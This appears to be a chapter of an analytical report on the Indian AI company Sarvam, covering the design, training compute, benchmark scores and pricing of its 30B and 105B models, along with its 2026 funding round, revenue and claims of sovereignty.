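Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B are both mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token, whereas an ordinary language model uses all of them. Sarvam-105B has sets of 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the eight most suitable ones. One more expert, shared by all tokens, always runs, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*. About 10.3 billion of the model's 105 billion parameters are active for each token. It therefore needs enough memory for all its parameters, but only about as much computation as a model a tenth the size. Sarvam-30B has about 2.4 billion active parameters.

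This design can fail if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the others then learn nothing. Sarvam AI reports that it kept the load even across experts by adjusting how likely each expert was to be chosen during training.

Sarvam designed its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, to reduce the "tokenisation tax" on Indian languages. Engineers judge a tokenizer partly by its fertility, the average number of tokens it needs for a word. A 60-word answer in Telugu takes 360 tokens at a fertility of six and 120 at a fertility of two. Sarvam says its tokenizer is more efficient than other open-source ones across India's 22 official languages, which use 12 scripts, and that the advantage is large for less common languages such as Odia and Santali. It also says that, on the same chip, Sarvam-30B produces three to six times as many tokens as a comparable model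 from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that the gap in Indian languages can reach ten times once the tokenizer is taken into account.

The training had three main stages:

1. **Pre-training.** The models learned to predict text: 12 trillion tokens for Sarvam-105B and 16 trillion for Sarvam-30B. The text included code, web pages, mathematics and a substantial share in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Towards the end, Sarvam trained the models to handle long documents.
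2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Sarvam trained the models on prompts paired with good answers, and on records of software agents using tools. It added safety examples, some of them about risks specific to India.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The models attempted problems in mathematics, coding and web search. Programs checked the answers where they could, and a marking scheme covered the rest. Training then strengthened whatever had earned high marks. Sarvam spent most of the attempts on problems the models solved only some of the time, since a model learns little from a problem it always or never solves.

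Raghavan's claim that the models do not depend on anyone else's data is slightly overstated. Sarvam took some fine-tuning prompts from open datasets and used other developers' open-source models to sort problems by difficulty. It also relied heavily on synthetic text in pre-training, and its description of that stage does not name the models that generated the text. But the parameters are Sarvam's own work, unlike those of its previous model, Sarvam-M, which was adapted from a model by the French company Mistral. Sarvam-M came out in May 2025, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m*.

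### Five days on 4,096 chips

Sarvam has not needed an enormous amount of computing so far. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For Sarvam-105B this gives:

6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations

An H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the number format usually used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes Sarvam achieved 40% of that maximum. Pre-training would then have taken about 520,000 H100-hours, or just over five days on all 4,096 chips. The same calculation for Sarvam-30B gives about 160,000 H100-hours, or less than two days.

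The true figure was certainly higher. The rule of thumb omits some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Mixtures of experts are also harder to run efficiently, because tokens have to move between chips to reach their experts. At 20% utilisation, the five days would become more than ten.

Much of the computing happens outside the final run. Sarvam tried several mixtures of training data before settling on one, and each trial meant training a model, probably a small one. Generating synthetic text also takes computing. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a huge number of answers, many of them wrong. Chips fail during long runs, and engineers sometimes find a mistake that forces them to restart from a point several days earlier. Sarvam has not published a total for any of this computing.

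At an assumed $3 an hour, pre-training both models would have cost about $2 million, far less than Raghavan's figure of $25–30 million. Salaries, experiments and Sarvam's other products presumably account for most of the difference. This fits his argument that the scarce thing is knowing how to train a model, since a team that already knew everything Sarvam learned could repeat the final run for a small part of what Sarvam spent.

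The project was still small by international standards. Business Today reported that 30 to 40 people worked on the models, about 15 of them in the core group. Jaspreet Bindra, founder of the advisory firm AI & Beyond, told the magazine that the achievement was significant given these limits, but added, "Sometimes we take too much pride in frugality."

### Sarvam's own scorecard

Sarvam compared its larger model with three open-weight models of roughly similar size: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba. The table gives about half of the results on Sarvam's model card, which the Hugging Face user justkapoor copied in *sarvam-105b*. Higher scores are better.

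| Test | Sarvam-105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Short programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 49.5 | 21.3 | not given | 38.0 |
| Customer service with tools (τ²-Bench) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
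| Open-ended chat (Arena Hard) | 71.0 | 68.1 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| Writing (Writing Bench) | 80.5 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 60.9 |

Sarvam-105B came first on five of the card's 15 tests and last on two, writing and software repair. The customer-service result matters most for the company's business because the test resembles the work its customers want done. The model has to hold a conversation, look things up and complete a task.

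Sarvam had a weak score on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model is given a description of a fault in a real open-source program and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. It did much better on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are short and self-contained. A model can be good at such problems and still struggle to fix a large program that other people wrote.

Some of Sarvam's published numbers are inconsistent. In its launch post, Sarvam listed the Qwen model's SWE-bench Verified score as 34.46, but the model card lists 60.9. The lower score moves Sarvam from last place to third. The post also leaves out the writing test. Sarvam gives the 30B model's AIME score as 88.3 in the text but 80.0 in the table beside it. The larger model scored 88.3, so somebody probably copied the wrong figure.

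Sarvam-30B did less well against the rivals Sarvam chose for comparison. On the customer-service test it scored 45.7, the lowest of the five models with a result, while Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash scored 79.5. That is awkward for Sarvam, which was using the 30B model to run its phone agents. The company may have had good reasons to prefer it, including its speed and its performance in Indian languages, which this test does not measure.

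At the launch, Kumar said that the 105B model beat DeepSeek's much larger R1 on several benchmarks and was cheaper than Google's Gemini Flash, according to New Kerala's *Sarvam AI Launches 30B & 105B Models, Claims Edge Over Global Rivals*. In Sarvam's figures, the 105B model is ahead of R1 on competition mathematics and web search but behind it on general knowledge and software repair. Sarvam described the larger models in this comparison as belonging to a previous generation.

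Sarvam's model was well behind the current generation. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 about three months before Sarvam published its model. According to LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*, GPT-5.2 scored 80.0 on SWE-bench Verified and Sarvam's model scored 45.0. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, were 34.5 and 11.2. GPT-5.2 is a much more expensive kind of model, so the gap is weak evidence of whether Sarvam spent its money well, but it shows how far India's best-known model was from the frontier.

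### What outside testers found

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. In April 2026, Sarvam-105B scored 18 and Sarvam-30B scored 12, while the leading models scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Sarvam-M, the company's earlier adaptation of a foreign model, had scored 8, so the company did much better by training from scratch.

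Models of similar size scored higher than Sarvam-105B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 33, Mistral Small 4 scored 27 and GLM-4.5-Air scored 23. Sarvam's scorecard was more favourable to its model, showing Sarvam-105B ahead of GLM-4.5-Air in 13 of 15 tests.

The choice of tests explains at least part of the difference. A third of the tests on Sarvam's card are mathematics, one of the model's strengths. Artificial Analysis gave more weight to two of its weaknesses. On a hard test of programming and other work in a computer terminal, Sarvam-105B completed 1.5% of the tasks, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. The other weakness was factual reliability, which Artificial Analysis tests by asking factual questions and subtracting marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Sarvam-105B tried to answer far more questions than it should have and scored −60. Any score below zero means a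 model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Guessing is dangerous on an advice line, but less so when the model mostly rephrases official answers, as it does in Maharashtra's farm adviser. Sarvam-105B would suit that kind of rephrasing much better than answering questions about pests from memory.

The outside results did confirm one of Sarvam's claims. Artificial Analysis scored Sarvam-105B at 25 and GLM-4.5-Air at 21 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Sarvam-105B also did better on a test of ordinary professional work.

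The score of 18 is not comparable with more recent scores, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones. When it introduced version 4.0 of the index, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, although the models had not changed, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests again, giving more weight to agents, and by late November it was using version 5.0.1. At that time, its page *Sarvam* listed the 105B model without a score on that version.

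LLMBase's *105B (high)*, a listing that draws on Artificial Analysis's data, gives a figure of 6.2 but not the version of the index. The drop from 18 is more likely due to harder tests than to a worse model.

### Who judged the Indian languages?

Sarvam's most important claim about its models is that they are better than foreign ones in Indian languages, which none of the scores cited so far measure. Sarvam's evidence is a benchmark it designed itself, on which Sarvam-105B won 90% of its comparisons with other models.

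Sarvam started with 110 English prompts, 50 for general conversation and 20 each for science, mathematics and coding. It had them translated into all 22 official languages, both in each language's own script and in the Latin letters many Indians use when texting. Two models answered each prompt, and Google's Gemini 3 chose the better answer based on fluency, use of the right language and script, usefulness, and length. To help Gemini judge usefulness, Sarvam supplied English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On science, mathematics and coding alone, the win rate was 84%.

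The test has several strengths. Google, which makes Gemini, has no reason to favour Sarvam, and Sarvam published the prompts so that others could repeat the test. It also includes romanised text, which many benchmarks ignore even though a Telugu speaker might well type that way.

But prompts translated from English mostly cover what English speakers ask about. They are unlikely to include a question about hari ba, the flowers that Ho cooks use in Jharkhand, or the name that farmers in one district use for a cotton disease. Sarvam also used Gemini to judge answers in languages such as Santali, in which Gemini may itself be weak. In those languages, a fluent answer could win even if a native speaker would find it odd or wrong.

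A win rate also doesn't measure how good the winning answers are. If one model gives a poor answer and the other replies in the wrong script, the poor answer wins. 葉 (2026) reported in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* that when Sarvam tested the November version, it also retested the February one, which scored only 30.1 on Sarvam's measure of Indian-language ability. The November version scored 79.1. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the 30.1 does not refute the 90%, but it suggests that a model could win 90% of its comparisons and still need substantial improvement.

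Sarvam tested all 22 languages, but its documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, lists support for only English and the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Telugu is one of those ten, so the cotton farmer is covered, but a Santali speaker probably isn't, even though the tokenizer handles her script efficiently.

The documentation still advertises the 90% win rate, although the service now runs the November version and foreign models have improved since March. A more convincing test would have native speakers write the questions and grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would also include the cheap foreign models an Indian company might buy, and use spoken as well as typed questions.

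### The November version

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released new weights for the 105B model as Sarvam-105B-1711. Kumar described it as one of the best models in the "Flash-Lite class", after Google's name for its small, low-cost models. This comparison is more modest than the ones he made in February and more useful to customers, who would mostly be choosing between Sarvam and models of that kind.

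Across eight tests of conversational agents, the new version averaged 73.9, up from 42.6 for the February version. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3, according to figures from an X user that Kanchwala reported in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Sarvam ran the tests itself, and notes on its model card that nobody has audited the results in a real bank, call centre or government office. Some caution about the near-tie with Google is reasonable, because Artificial Analysis judged the February version more harshly than Sarvam did. The improvement since February is harder to doubt, because Sarvam ran both versions on the same tests.

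Sarvam achieved this without making the model larger, which suggests the February version performed below what was possible at its size. Foreign rivals' scores had also suggested this.

The new version is also cheap. Sarvam charges ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. Assuming three input tokens for every output token, the blended price is ₹13.75, or about $0.15. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same blended price. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.85. Kanchwala's report mistakenly converts the ₹25 output price to $0.15, but the claim that Sarvam charges less than a fifth of Google's price is correct if both figures are blended.

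For the advice line, suppose each answer needs 3,000 tokens of input, mostly instructions and weather data, and 300 tokens of output. The language model would cost about four paise (₹0.04) per answer, or perhaps around 20 paise at Google's higher price. Both are far below the ₹1 per request that Nilekani wanted, though speech recognition and the synthetic voice cost extra. The 16-paise difference would hardly matter to a small charity, but over a billion calls it would come to ₹160 million.

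The price may not last, since Sarvam calls it introductory and guarantees it only until the end of 2026. The model was free in April, the company announced a price of $0.80 per million tokens in July, and it was charging $0.44 just before the November release. Raghavan accuses foreign companies of dumping, but an outsider cannot tell whether Sarvam's own price covers its costs.

Some of the saving is real, however. Faisal reports that Sarvam doubled the number of tokens the model can produce per second on one GPU. Sarvam has also published a 65-gigabyte compressed version, which stores most parameters with about four bits each and fits on a single Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory. A bank could therefore run the model in its own office without sending customers' documents elsewhere. The saving depends partly on imported technology. Nvidia had earlier described a fourfold speedup for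 Sarvam's models, half from better software and half from newer Nvidia chips and the four-bit format.

Sarvam faces tougher competition from Chinese models than from Google's. The programmer Simon Willison noted in the summer that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million tokens of input and $0.27 per million of output, nearly the same as Sarvam's converted prices of about $0.11 and $0.27. DeepSeek's model scored 50 on a later and harder version of the index on which Sarvam's February model had scored 18. The exact gap can't be calculated from scores on different versions, but it was probably large, and Sarvam's November version would have to be much better to close it. An Indian customer would then need some other reason to choose Sarvam, such as better Telugu, a model that fits on one card or a preference for an Indian supplier.

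Anyone can also adapt the 105B model under its licence. Sarvam has adapted it to make Prism, a model for quick automated decisions that responds in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*.

### A trillion parameters by January?

In late July 2026, at Sarvam's first developer conference, Kumar announced that the company was training a model with more than a trillion parameters. Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Kumar expected it within six months, or by about the end of January 2027. He wanted it to be competitive in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Sarvam also appointed Devendra Singh Chaplot, who had worked at Mistral, to advise on the project.

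Sarvam has said little in public about how the training is going. In November, Business Standard still described the model as a plan. The further releases Kumar promised that month were models for vision, speech and small devices.

Sarvam could do the computing for the new model if it has enough chips. If the model also has a tenth of its parameters active and is trained on 12 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times as many as for Sarvam-105B. Pre-training would take about seven weeks at 40% utilisation on a cluster like the one Sarvam used before. Developers often use more text for a larger model, and experiments and reinforcement learning would need additional computing. Sarvam would also need other chips, because its subsidised access ended in March 2026.

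Making the model good will be harder than making it large. In April OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which is about the same size as Sarvam-105B, scored nearly twice as high on the same tests, so a lack of parameters was not Sarvam's main problem. The November version suggests that the team has since learned to get much better results from a model, at least for conversation. But Kumar has promised a model for coding and cybersecurity, where Sarvam started from 1.5% on Artificial Analysis's terminal test. Customers in those fields would also compare it with the newer models that American and Chinese companies are selling in early 2027.

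## What did Sarvam raise in 2026, and what does the round show?

Sarvam raised about $308 million in 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. The money should pay for a much larger model and for a few thousand chips for a year or two, though Amazon alone spends as much in about half a day. The round is good evidence that Sarvam can attract investors, but weaker evidence for the view that India should build its own models. Sarvam's customers mostly pay it to apply AI in banking, insurance and government, and by November some of the AI it sold was Chinese.

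### The terms

According to Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026), the first close of the round on 15 June brought in $234 million towards a target of $300 million. At a first close, one group of investors commits its money while the company keeps looking for the rest, so the "$300 million round" in that week's headlines was still $66 million short. HCLTech agreed to provide $150 million. Bessemer Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm, also joined, and existing shareholders Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners invested again.

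The rest came in August, when Nvidia led a group that invested $74 million, according to Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026). The group included the American investment firm Glade Brook Capital and two Indian firms, Activate and Gaja Capital. Kanchwala's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor In $75 Million Series B* (2026) gives $75 million for the same deal.

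A post-money valuation is the value that a funding round implies for a company, including the new money. It equals the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares. According to HCLTech's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026), filed with the Indian stock exchanges, HCLTech was paying ₹14.27 billion in cash for 41,421 shares, or 10.46% of Sarvam. Each share therefore cost about ₹345,000, and all the shares together were worth about ₹136 billion. Business Recorder's *India's HCLTech to buy 10.5% stake in Sarvam AI* (2026) converts HCLTech's payment to $150.7 million, and at that exchange rate the whole company was worth $1.44 billion. Sarvam's figure of $1.5 billion apparently included the $66 million it had yet to raise.

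The table shows roughly what each investor bought. Venture Intelligence's *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension led by NVIDIA* gives the stakes of Nvidia and Glade Brook, and a valuation of $1.51 billion after the August investment. The other August figures, and any stakes not given to two decimal places, are estimates that assume every investor paid the same price per share.

| Investor | Amount | Share of Sarvam bought |
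|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | $151 million | about 10%, after the August investment |
| Bessemer, Khosla and Peak XV | about $83 million | about 5.5% |
| Nvidia | about $25 million | 1.66% |
| Glade Brook | about $20 million | 1.33% |
| Activate, Gaja and others | about $29 million | about 2% |
| **Total** | **about $308 million** | **about 20%** |

Nvidia's name dominated the August headlines, but on this estimate it provided only about 8% of the round. HCLTech provided nearly half.

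### Did Lightspeed take part?

Press reports conflict over whether Lightspeed, an early investor in Sarvam, joined the first close. Entrepreneur India lists it among the June investors, while Business Today reported that it did not participate. Sarvam's announcement supports Business Today, because it names Khosla and Peak XV as the existing investors who took part and does not mention Lightspeed. Lightspeed's website also dates its investment to 2023 and lists it as Series A, an earlier funding stage.

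The confusion may have started with predictions. Outlook Business' *India's Sarvam AI Eyes $350 Mn Round Backed by Nvidia, Amazon*, which drew on a story in The Economic Times, predicted that Lightspeed would invest again and that Amazon and Prosperity7 Ventures would also take part. Sarvam named neither Amazon nor Prosperity7 in June. Lightspeed's absence is hard to interpret. An early investor knows a company better than newcomers do, so its absence can be a warning, but venture firms also skip later rounds because a fund has little money left.

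The US government's June order cutting off Fable 5 can hardly have caused the round. The order came late on a Friday, and Sarvam announced its first close on the Monday. By then, Sarvam was already in advanced talks at a valuation of about $1.5 billion, and Business Today described months of speculation before the announcement. The order may have made the investors feel better about the deal. The August investors paid about the same price, but this is weak evidence that the order made no difference, because Nvidia and Glade Brook had been in talks before June.

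### What the money buys

Sarvam told ThePrint that 30–50% of the $300 million, or $90–150 million, would go to computing (*Built in India, served in India*, 2026). The company also planned to open a San Francisco office to attract researchers, though it would still do most of its hiring in India. Some of the money would pay for engineers who work alongside a customer's staff until the software is running properly.

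How much computing this buys depends on the price of a GPU-hour. At ₹150, an assumed price that would be cheap without a subsidy, and ₹95 to the dollar, the sums are:

$90 million × 95 ÷ 150 = 57 million GPU-hours

$150 million × 95 ÷ 150 = 95 million GPU-hours

Sarvam trained its two large models on a 4,096-chip cluster. Running a cluster of that size for a year takes about 36 million GPU-hours, so at the subsidised price the money would last 1.6 to 2.6 years. But Sarvam's subsidised access ended in March. At $3 an hour, the commercial price assumed earlier for its training costs, the same money would buy 30–50 million GPU-hours, enough for 10 to 17 months.

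Even the lower figure is more than enough for training. On the earlier estimate, the final training run for Sarvam's trillion-parameter model would use about five million GPU-hours. Experiments and failed attempts could raise the total to several times that and still leave some of the budget unused. Inference is likely to use up the rest, because it continues for as long as customers use the model, but it also brings in revenue.

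Sarvam wants more computing power than this round can fund. In *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, Dhruvaraj (2026) reports that Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. At $3 per chip per hour, which is probably too low for Blackwells, running 2,000 chips for a year would cost about $53 million. Running 10,000 would cost about $263 million, and the computing budget would last between four and seven months.

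Sarvam would need far more revenue or more investors to run 10,000 chips, and it told ThePrint it expected to raise money again. It also has a data-centre partnership with HCLTech in the eastern state of Odisha. Dhruvaraj puts the partnership at $1.5 billion, about five times the funding round, so most of the money will have to come from elsewhere.

### Is it too little for the frontier?

Krishnadevan called the June money a blockbuster by the standards of Indian start-ups and "a drop in the ocean" by those of frontier AI. The largest technology companies' spending plans support the second comparison. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At that rate, Amazon would spend $308 million in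 about 12 hours.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Sarvam, because Amazon's total includes data centres that it will use for many years and rent to many customers, and much of the spending has nothing to do with training a model. The round is large by Sarvam's own standards, about ten times the $25–30 million that Raghavan said its February models had cost.

Whether $308 million is enough therefore depends on what Sarvam builds with it. It looks like plenty for a Telugu voice service. But Sarvam intends its next large model for software agents, coding and cybersecurity, where some of its rivals can spend hundreds of times as much. Kumar said after the August investment that he was most excited by the chance to build "frontier-class AI systems from India". Krishnadevan's objection applies fully to that ambition.

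### Why an IT services company led the round

HCLTech makes most of its money from the same kind of work as Infosys. Krishnadevan points out that Indian firms have done this work for three decades with skilled labour, mostly on foreign-owned platforms. If AI takes over routine programming and customer support, clients may pay less for labour and more for models, computing and data. He argues that HCLTech is buying a stake in Sarvam in case that happens.

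HCLTech gave the stock exchanges three reasons for the investment. It wants to:

- build language models for particular industries and clients, at a good price for their performance;
- use Sarvam's abilities in many languages, both in India and abroad;
- sell AI to governments and regulated businesses that want it kept local and secure.

Sovereignty plays no part in the first of these. Sovereignty is also an awkward selling point outside India. A German hospital worried about depending on American AI would replace one foreign supplier with another by choosing Sarvam. HCLTech could offer the hospital a model to run on its own machines, which is a real advantage, but the hospital could also get one from Mistral or DeepSeek.

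Sarvam and HCLTech have agreed that Sarvam will build the platforms and HCLTech will build applications for particular industries on top of them, according to Agarwal (2026), in *Here's why HCLTech is betting $150 million on Sarvam*. HCLTech would thus be applying AI, as Nilekani recommends, while owning a tenth of Sarvam. It can earn profits from its clients if he is right that the profits will go to those who apply AI, and its shares in Sarvam may rise if they go to model-makers instead. Because HCLTech could gain in either case, its investment is not an endorsement of either view.

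HCLTech can also afford to lose its investment, which equals about two months of its revenue from advanced AI work. Its press office announced the deal in *Sarvam raises $234 million in first close of $300 million Series B* (2026) and has since put that revenue at an annualised $876 million. Nothing in the filing gives HCLTech exclusive rights to Sarvam's models or stops it from installing other companies' models.

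### Confidence in whom?

Raghavan presented HCLTech's investment as "a unique example of an Indian corporate helping build foundational strength in AI". The investment is evidence that some Indian companies will risk serious money on building models, but, as "unique" implies, other large Indian companies had not done the same.

The enthusiasm has not spread to many other start-ups either. Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) cited figures from the data firm Tracxn showing that start-ups building AI for Indian languages had raised $399 million in 2026 by late October. Sarvam took $346 million of that, and all the others together raised only $53 million. Tracxn's figure for Sarvam looks too high. It is almost $40 million more than the $308 million Sarvam raised in June and August, and very close to the $349 million that Dhruvaraj gives for all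 of Sarvam's funding since 2023. Using $308 million instead, Sarvam's share is still about 85%.

Investors have in effect picked the kind of national champion that Raghavan wants the government to support. They are confident in his company, and perhaps believe that India has room for only one like it. They would probably have spread their money more widely if they had expected model-building to become a thriving Indian industry.

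A company with a high valuation can still leave its original business. Krutrim was also valued at more than $1 billion before it gave up model-building for cloud services. According to Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* (2026), Krutrim's revenue nearly tripled in the last financial year, to more than six times Sarvam's.

### What Sarvam sells

According to HCLTech's filing, Sarvam had no revenue in the financial year to March 2024, ₹15 million in the year to March 2025 and an unaudited ₹451 million (about $4.8 million) in the year to March 2026. Revenue grew thirtyfold in the last year, but from almost nothing, and investors valued the company at more than 300 times its annual sales.

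Sarvam was also losing a lot of money. Venture Intelligence gives a net loss of about ₹1.02 billion for the year to March 2025, when Sarvam earned very little. HCLTech did not disclose Sarvam's profit or loss for the following year. Future costs will be much higher, because running 2,000 Blackwell chips at $3 an hour each would cost nearly five times the 2025 loss every year.

Sarvam told ThePrint that more than 90% of its usage came from paying businesses and government bodies. Its named customers include the insurers SBI Life and LIC, the lender Tata Capital and the payments company CRED. It also supplies voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar. The company planned to concentrate on Samvaad, a product that holds spoken conversations, and Akshar, which turns paper documents into digital records.

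In June Sarvam said its systems were handling more than two million conversations a day, twice as many as two months before. If each lasted one minute and Sarvam charged one rupee for it, they would bring in about ₹730 million a year. That would be a substantial increase on its revenue for the previous year, but still less than $8 million.

If investors eventually value Sarvam at 20 times its annual revenue, which would still be generous, it will need sales of $75 million to be worth $1.5 billion. That is about 16 times its sales in the last financial year. It may also be as much as all Indian companies together now spend on AI, based on an estimate by Mohapatra, the Lightspeed partner. To reach those sales, Sarvam needs the Indian market to grow very quickly or has to find customers abroad.

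This makes HCLTech's foreign clients valuable, and it helps explain why Sarvam hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, formerly managing director of Google Cloud India, as president and chief business officer in November. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) took his arrival as a sign of changing priorities and described turning good research into a lasting global business as the harder test.

Citing the research firm Sensor Tower, Dhruvaraj reports that Indians spent about ₹622 million on the Claude app and about ₹1.13 billion on ChatGPT between April and June 2026. Each of these foreign apps took in more in that quarter than Sarvam did in the entire previous financial year. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India by May. Sarvam has mostly avoided competing for consumers, and sells to organisations that want spoken Telugu, local hosting or someone to install the software for them.

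Some of Sarvam's biggest projects were widely used, but it is hard to tell how much people benefited. Sarvam says its voice agents collected data from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry, more than 50 times as many as Bharat-VISTAAR had served by August. But these farmers were supplying information, and would benefit only if officials later did something useful with it. Sarvam also says a phone campaign supported cheap renewals for 45 million insurance policyholders, but it does not say how many renewed because of a call.

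Krishnadevan argues that figures like these show that organisations have tried Sarvam's products, but not that they will buy them again. Investors would learn much more from contracts that customers renew after a trial than from another count of conversations.

### Renting out Chinese models

Token Factory, the service that rents out models on chips in India, makes Sarvam look even less like a company devoted to its own models. At its launch on 16 November, it offered models including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Bordoloi compares the service to Together AI and Fireworks AI, American companies that also run other developers' models for a fee. He thinks a start-up would help nobody if it failed because its founders put ideological purity before survival.

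This business could soon be larger than everything else Sarvam does. In the summer, another version of DeepSeek's cheap Flash model cost about $0.17 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for each output token. At that price, the 450 billion tokens a day that Sarvam was already processing on one DeepSeek model would bring in about $78,000 a day, or $28 million a year. That is roughly six times Sarvam's revenue in its last financial year.

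The true figure may be much lower, because providers often charge far less for text that a program sends repeatedly, and some of the use may have been promotional or Sarvam's own. Sarvam also has to pay for the chips, and anyone else with chips can download the same model and compete on price. Still, even a quarter of that sum would exceed Sarvam's total sales in the year to March 2026.

Sarvam's revenue fits the use-case view fairly well. Customers pay for answered calls, digitised documents and cheap tokens, and Sarvam offers whichever models they want. Its spending fits the domestic-model view, because a good part of it goes into training. Raghavan said in June that the company's ambition was to "diffuse this technology widely in India", a goal consistent with Nilekani's view.

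Some of Sarvam's own models clearly help it to sell. Bessemer's *Sarvam AI* (2026) calls the company's speech recognition and synthetic voices state of the art for Indian languages. Bessemer has just invested in Sarvam and so has reason to praise it, but a voice business does need good speech models, and Sarvam's transcribe more than 500,000 hours of audio a month. Nilekani has long wanted Indians to build such models, but he objects to building an Indian general-purpose model. It is less clear how much Sarvam's customers care about having one between the speech recognition and the synthetic voice in a call.

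### How sovereign is Sarvam itself?

The founders own 38.44% of Sarvam after the August investment, according to Venture Intelligence. HCLTech's share of about 10% brings the total to a little over 48%. Other Indian shareholders may take it past half, but American venture firms own a substantial part of the company, which Krishnadevan finds ironic for a business that sells sovereignty.

Foreign shareholders are a less immediate danger than foreign suppliers because they cannot stop the supply of chips. But they want a return on their money, so they might press Sarvam to cut back on expensive training, concentrate on reselling other developers' models, or accept an offer from a foreign buyer. An Indian investor who wanted a return might do the same. A worried government would therefore need an agreement about what happens if Sarvam changes its strategy or is sold, because checking the shareholders'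 nationality would not be enough.

Sarvam depends much more heavily on Nvidia. According to Nvidia, Sarvam used its chips, software libraries, networking equipment and Nemotron training datasets. The datasets are another reason to doubt Raghavan's claim that the models do not rely on anyone else's data. Nvidia is now also a shareholder, having invested about $25 million. Sarvam plans to spend several times that on computing, and some of that money will reach Nvidia through the data-centre companies that buy its chips. Nvidia gains when almost anyone trains a large model, so its investment is not strong evidence of confidence in Sarvam's models in particular.

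The planned San Francisco office would bring in skills that are scarce in India, but work done there could fall under American export controls. US policy could also affect the use of Chinese models. If the US government sanctioned Moonshot, which makes Kimi, a company with American shareholders and chips would have strong reasons to stop renting out the model.

Sarvam could therefore keep its existing Indian-hosted services running without foreign permission, but could not expand them much. This independence is useful but falls well short of the "full-stack sovereign AI" that Sarvam advertises.

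### What can an investment prove about national policy?

The 2026 round shows that an Indian team can raise about $300 million in private money for a business that includes training large models, and that an Indian IT company will supply almost half of it. It does not show that the business will succeed, or even that its investors think it probably will.

Suppose an investor thinks Sarvam has a 10% chance of someday being worth $20 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. The expected value is $2 billion, so a price of $1.5 billion might look fair if the wait were short, even though the investor would probably lose everything. A venture capital firm can accept that risk because it owns shares in many companies, but a government that relied on Sarvam alone for a critical service could not.

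The investors' interests also differ from the country's. If Sarvam trained 50 engineers who left to start rivals, India would gain but the shareholders might lose. A backup model that kept a hospital working through the next American order could be worth far more to patients than Sarvam could charge for it. Private investors will put too little money into such benefits, so the small size of the round is not an argument against public support. Sarvam's shareholders could also profit from renting DeepSeek's models to Indian companies while India learned little about training its own.

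The valuation is an especially poor argument for government support because it already reflects some. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, puts Sarvam's public grants and computing support at ₹2.47 billion, about what Raghavan said the February models cost to build. Sarvam plans to sell to government and defence, and Bessemer's partners cite India's self-reliance policy among their reasons for investing. If investors valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion partly because they expected the state to keep buying from it, the valuation isn't independent evidence that the state should do so.

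Sarvam's customers could provide better evidence. The company now runs its own model and several Chinese ones on the same kind of service, so an insurer could try each on the same calls without knowing which was which. If customers chose Sarvam's model at the same price, or paid more for it, that would show that training it produced something they wanted. If they couldn't tell the difference, the case for training would depend on the skills it gives Indian engineers and the risk that India will lose access to good new Chinese models.

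## Can India do both, and what has its government paid for?

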